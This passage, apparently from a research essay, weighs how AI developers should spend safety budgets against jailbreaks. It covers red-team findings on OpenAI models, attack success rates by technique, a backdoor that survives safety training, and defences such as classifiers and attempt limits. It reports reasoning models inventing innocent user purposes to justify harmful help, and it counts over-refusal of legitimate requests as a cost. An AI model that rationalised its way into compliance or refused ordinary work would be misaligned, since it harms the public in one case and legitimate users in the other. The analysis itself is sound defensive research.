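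GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the layers need separate tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes significant improvements to the classifiers and other outer safeguards for GPT-5.6, and further investment in the model's own refusals for Astra. This fits the table, where trained refusals were about as weak in GPT-5.6 Sol as in GPT-5.5 and then improved sharply. Someone who attacked only the finished products could have seen progress between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and wrongly credited it to safety training.

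GPT-6 Luna also provides some support for Davies's claim about investment. It scored close to GPT-5.6 Sol on most of OpenAI's health tests, but far fewer of the biology jailbreaks worked on it than on Sol. This suggests that the newer training, rather than greater capability, made Luna more robust. However, health questions are only one measure of capability, and OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher robustness scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

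Astra wrongly refused slightly more harmless biology requests than GPT-5.6 Sol (2.2% versus 1.1%), while unsafe responses to the most serious requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%.

OpenAI also tested Astra with adaptive attackers, which converse over several turns and change strategy after each reply. Astra passed a test of *n* attempts only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI plots the results against *n* and reports an improvement on earlier models. It considers this promising evidence that the training generalises, because these attackers were quite different from those used in training. This tests attacker effort better than the fixed prompts do, though the attackers were still OpenAI's own.

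In a related test of prompt injection, Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The estimate was 8.5% for Astra with safeguards on and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Experts against the whole product

In tests of the complete GPT-5.5 product, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks that took an AI agent several steps. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version was better.

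Six hours is close to the seven hours that the institute reported for biology in 2025. Testers still got past the safeguards of a newer model from a leading company within a working day. The similar times don't mean that progress has stalled, because the subjects and probably the testers were different.

For Astra, OpenAI gave four private organisations special access, including information on which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attack. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, an attack had to get forbidden help and leave the model able to do the task well, so a jailbreak that produced poor answers might not have qualified. OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the organisations spent, so the result can't be compared with the six hours for GPT-5.5.

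OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software exploits, and the company says it has put measures in place against them. One part of its automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computation of the model under attack. The attackers in this testing could also read Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. A large search with inside information is useful for finding weaknesses before release, but we can't infer from it how long an outsider would need.

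SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran a simpler test of whether Astra with its safeguards refused harmful biology requests and answered harmless ones. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Its responses to the other 17.1% of harmful requests weren't necessarily dangerous, since SecureBio had noted in its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that non-refusals can vary a lot in risk.

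## How should a safety training budget be spent?

The simplest way to spend more on safety training is to add more examples of the kind a developer already has. In the few experiments that varied the number of examples, the benefit of adding more fell quickly, though the remaining room for improvement depended on the attack.

### The first few examples do most of the work

Minder and colleagues post-trained each of their models on 300,000 conversations, 10% of them about safety. They then repeated the post-training with safety shares of 0%, 5%, 30% and 60%, keeping the total the same. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply when the share rose from 0% to 5% (15,000 safety conversations), and only modestly after that. Going from 5% to 60% took twelve times as many safety conversations and replaced more than half of the general ones.

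*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) got a similar result with much less data. It studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Training on maths or code had raised these models' compliance with plain harmful requests from less than 5% to between 60% and 95%. The models could still classify nearly all the requests as unsafe, but while working out an answer they often invented an innocent purpose for the user, such as testing a shop's security, and then helped.

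Adding about 50 examples of reasoning about safety to 1,000 science and maths examples cut the attack success rate against one seven-billion-parameter model from 80.2% to 4.9%. The model's scores on maths and science tests didn't fall.

The model began as a Qwen assistant that already refused nearly all such requests, so the 50 examples mostly preserved refusals that Qwen's developers had trained into it. The models in the persona experiment had no earlier post-training, and they were trained on 300 times as many safety examples. Safety data made up about 5% of both datasets, but the number of examples differed so much that 5% is hardly a rule a developer can apply to a new model.

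### Which attacks the extra examples stop

The persona experiment's attack success rate (ASR) is an average over eight benchmarks. At the usual 10% safety share, the individual rates ranged from under 1% to 45%, with the highest for PAIR, the rewriting attack. The average could therefore level off because the weak attacks already almost never succeed, or because more data of this kind doesn't help against the strong ones. The graph of the different safety shares shows only the average, so readers can't use it to distinguish these explanations. If PAIR stayed at 45%, the average would stay above 5.6%, however many examples the developer added.

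Yong and Bach do report separate attacks. These are the ASRs before and after they added the 50 examples:

| Test | Qwen 7B before | Llama 8B before | Qwen 7B after | Llama 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 80.2% | 81.7% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| Adaptive attack | 85.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| Requests in the past tense | 88.6% | 89.4% | 16.8% | 17.2% |
| Prefilled start of the answer | 92.1% | 93.8% | 14.6% | 14.4% |
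| WildJailbreak (disguised requests) | 90.7% | 94.1% | 19.7% | 24.6% |

The safety examples contained only plain harmful requests, but training on them also helped protect against disguised ones. On the Qwen model, the protection gap was 71 to 78 points for every attack. Disguised requests still worked about one time in five, four times as often as plain ones. The judge counted any answer with at least one useful detail as a success, so some of these successes are probably of little use to an attacker.

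Using all 1,000 examples in the safety dataset instead of 50 lowered the Llama model's ASR on WildJailbreak by only 3.2 points, to 21.4%. (The comparison may not be clean, because the dataset's creators added the data after the reasoning training instead of mixing it in.) RECAP, a different training method that uses flawed reasoning as training material, reached 11.3%. Yong and Bach conclude that safety data needs to include adversarial prompts. A developer who tested only plain requests would have seen an ASR of 8.1% with 50 examples and 7.8% with 1,000, and might have concluded that further spending on safety training would not help.

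### Does a larger model need a larger safety budget?

Counting examples leaves out part of the cost, because each one takes more computation on a larger model. In a single-author preprint from October 2026, Canale proposes measuring an *alignment burden*, the amount of a stated resource that a stated training method needs to bring a model to a stated safety target. The resource can be data or computation. The burden can also be the number of failures that a fixed red-teaming effort finds, or the capability a model loses on the way to the target. The proposed law is

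*B* = *aN*ᵅ,

where *N* is the size of the model, *a* sets the starting level and α sets how fast the burden grows. If a developer pretrains every size on the same corpus, pretraining computation grows in proportion to *N*. An α below 1 then means that safety takes a shrinking share of the total as models grow, and an α above 1 means that it takes a growing share.

Canale estimated α for one case by reanalysing adversarial training data released by Howe and colleagues. The data cover eight Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, trained to detect spam. The target was an ASR of at most 10% against a 128-step gradient search, with accuracy on ordinary emails within two points of its starting value. The computation needed to reach this target grew as *N*^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. As a share of pretraining computation, it fell from about 0.3%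 for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

Larger models can need fewer rounds of adversarial training and still take more computation. The number of training examples needed fell as *N*^−0.42, where *N* is model size. A model ten times as large therefore needed 0.38 times as many examples, but each took about ten times as much computation, so the total rose by a factor of 3.8. The exponent of 0.60 for total computation gives nearly the same result, a factor of 4.0.

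The true exponent may be higher. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, and the attacks used in training grew stronger over those rounds. The small models therefore spent many rounds on weak attacks, which probably inflated the amount of training they needed and made that amount seem to grow more slowly with model size. Among the four smallest models, which shared a recipe, the estimate was 0.25, but its interval runs from −0.37 to 0.87. The training method also mattered. When the models trained on random tokens instead of gradient search, none reached the target with any amount of training tested.

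There are good reasons not to apply the 0.60 figure to an assistant. A spam filter chooses between two labels, one of which is correct, and these filters faced the same kind of attack in training and testing. An assistant can fail in many more ways, including partway through a conversation, and it has to keep answering harmless requests. The result is more relevant to the classifiers that developers place around a chatbot, because they also sort text into categories.

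Canale's second study used models closer to assistants (Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters) but didn't include jailbreaks. The computation needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size (the exponent α was −0.05). For reducing answers that favour power, wealth or the model's own survival, α was 0.48. Both exponents rose towards 1 among the largest models. For reducing sycophancy, defined as agreeing with the user's stated view, α was 0.89, but this estimate was too uncertain to show whether the true value is above or below 1.

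A safety training budget has to cover several risks at once, and the risk whose required effort grows fastest with model size eventually takes up most of it. Suppose two risks take the same effort to correct in a small model, but the effort grows as *N*^0.5 for one and *N*^1.2 for the other, where *N* is model size. The total at first grows as *N*^0.85, more slowly than the model. In a model a hundred times as large, the first risk takes 10 times as much effort and the second 251 times, so the second accounts for 96% of the total, which now grows faster than the model. Canale proves that fits to small models underestimate later growth whenever the total effort is a sum of such power laws.

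### What a tenfold harder attack would cost

The exponent for model size describes how the training compute needed to resist a given search grows as the model gets bigger. It doesn't cover bigger searches on the same model, for which Howe and colleagues found that the compute needed to attack rises more slowly than the compute used for defence.

For illustration, suppose that the cost of a successful attack grows with the square root of defence spending, and that an attack costs $10 when the developer has spent $100,000.

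| Defence spending | Cost of one successful attack | Added by the next $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $10.00 | $4.14 |
| $1 million | $31.62 | $1.54 |
| $10 million | $100.00 | $0.50 |

With an exponent of 0.5, raising the cost of an attack tenfold takes a hundredfold increase in spending. An exponent of 0.75 would reduce that to a 22-fold increase, while 0.25 would raise it to 10,000-fold. In the spam data, moving to a model ten times as large took about four times as much computation. If similar numbers held for assistants, keeping up with attackers would take far more money than keeping up with model size.

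The developer pays for this training once, though, while attackers pay for every attack. Raising the budget from $100,000 to $10 million costs the developer an extra $9.9 million and adds $90 to the cost of each attack. After 110,000 attacks, each requiring a separate search, the attackers' extra spending would equal the developer's. A popular chatbot could conceivably face that many.

If people share jailbreaks, however, only the person who finds a reusable prompt pays the extra $90. Finding and blocking published jailbreaks forces people to search again, so spending on that work makes the earlier spending on training more valuable. A developer who neglects this work may get very little from the $9.9 million.

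### What else the money could buy

Other defences are likely to be better value once another $100,000 of the same training adds only 50 cents to the cost of an attack. These defences differ in when the developer pays for them and which attackers they stop.

| Use of the money | When the developer pays | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the same safety data | Once per model | Restoring refusals that other training weakened | Disguises the data doesn't cover |
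| Varied attack data | Once per model, plus a continuing search for attacks | New versions of known attacks | Attacks nobody has found yet |
| Safety text in midtraining | Once per base model | Jailbreak resistance, starting from an existing checkpoint | Little effect on values in the persona experiment |
| Longer reasoning before answering | On every request | Requests whose purpose takes some working out | The model may talk itself into complying |
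| Classifiers | On every request | Narrow subjects with few harmless uses | Of no use once others run the model |
| Monitoring and repairs | Continuously | Jailbreaks that people share | The first users may get through |
| Limits on attempts | Mostly in lost or annoyed customers | Repeated sampling | Attackers with several accounts |

The best evidence for looking for new attacks, rather than training more on known ones, comes from an experiment on a different problem, backdoors. Canale planted a *backdoor* in five Qwen2.5 assistants of different sizes, so that they gave a fixed hostile reply whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour, but without the trigger, the backdoor survived in four of the five models. Jailbreaks are less arbitrary than planted triggers, and training on one way of disguising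 a request usually helps a little against others. Still, a few hundred examples of the right attack can fix a weakness that a much larger general dataset can't, so an hour of skilled red-teaming may be more useful than another batch of standard refusals.

Evidence is mixed on whether models become more robust when they reason for longer before answering. Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues as suggesting that more computation during inference can reliably improve robustness. Two results from earlier sections fit this. In Cisco's multi-turn tests, turning reasoning on roughly halved the attack success rate on Grok 4.1 Fast. Models trained to resist false notices also acted on fewer of them when they first had to rate each one's credibility.

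The maths-trained models, however, used their reasoning to find excuses for helping with harmful requests. Yong and Bach think this explains an earlier finding by Jiang and colleagues that reasoning models became much safer when they had to answer without thinking. Even after the 50 safety examples, about 37% of the Qwen model's safe responses followed reasoning that had tried to justify helping. Longer reasoning seems to help a model that has learned how to use it. It therefore makes more sense to pay for the few dozen examples that teach a model to reason about safety before paying for longer reasoning.

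Longer reasoning also uses more compute on every request. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the other 9,999 get the extra reasoning without needing it. A first check that uses little compute could limit longer reasoning to suspicious requests, just as the two-stage classifiers described earlier send only some traffic to the larger model. The evidence for classifiers is stronger. On queries from Anthropic's bounty programme, they lowered the ASR far more than safety training did, though that test put safety training at a disadvantage.

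Limiting attempts can substitute for training as a defense against repeated sampling. If a model complies with a request 0.1% of the time and an attacker gets 100 tries, the ASR is 9.5%. Training that cut the compliance rate tenfold would lower the ASR to 1.0%. Allowing only 10 tries would lower it by the same amount and take almost no computation.

Spending on a more accurate monitor also lets a provider set a stricter limit on suspicious requests, because fewer harmless requests count toward it. If a provider suspends accounts after 25 flagged requests and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, a customer who sends 1,000 harmless requests will get about one flag. If the monitor wrongly flags 5%, the same requests would produce about 50 flags, enough to get the account suspended.

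### Refusals and lost capability are part of the price

A developer could reach almost any target ASR by training a model to refuse everything. Canale proposes counting a model as having reached a target only if its over-refusal and capability loss also stay below stated limits.

Even a small rise in over-refusal blocks many legitimate requests, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a rise of one percentage point means refusing about 100 more harmless requests for every harmful one sent. That could easily outweigh the benefit of extra safety data that only modestly reduces jailbreaks. The published graph comparing different shares of safety data covers jailbreaks and values but not over-refusal, so it can't show whether the small gains beyond 5% outweighed any increase in over-refusal.

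Capability seems less affected. Minder and colleagues saw a small drop in the larger models whose midtraining included reflections, though not in the smaller ones, and the drop may have been due to chance. The problem may also look worse in small models than it is in large ones. According to Canale, earlier work found that models below about 10 billion parameters lost some capability when trained on human preferences, while models with 13 and 52 billion improved.

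### Early or late?

Safety work has reduced jailbreaks much more efficiently in post-training than in pretraining. In the smaller version of the persona experiment, writing the pretraining reflections took 2,631 GPU-hours, about 16 times as many as writing the post-training answers in the persona's voice, yet the answers lowered the average ASR far more. A developer can also repeat post-training when a new attack appears, without redoing pretraining.

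The main saving from midtraining is that a developer can start with an existing checkpoint. It did not reduce the cost of writing reflections, because the model that saw them only in midtraining needed the same set as the model that saw them from the start. The midtraining stage also took 1,900 GPU-hours at the larger scale, mainly because of padding around each document, though Minder and colleagues say that denser packing would remove most of the excess.

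The argument for spending early is that including reflections from the start of pretraining changed the models' values, while raising the safety share in post-training had little effect on them. At the end of pretraining, the model trained with reflections made risky choices in the moral dilemmas only 2.8 points less often than the ordinary model, but after identical post-training the difference was 18.2 points. A developer who judged the pretraining work by its effect on the base model would therefore probably have cancelled it.

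Early safety work should also take up a falling share of the total cost of training. The cost of annotating a corpus depends on the amount of text, and Minder and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining computation grows fourfold.

The right split depends largely on who will run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can retrain the model, add classifiers and limit attempts, so it can spend most of its jailbreak budget on varied attacks and post-training, and pay for pretraining work mainly to shape values or remove dangerous knowledge. A developer that releases the weights can't control these defences afterwards. Filtering the pretraining data is a better investment for that developer because its effects withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, while including reflections from the start of pretraining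 did not clearly protect refusals even against harmless fine-tuning.
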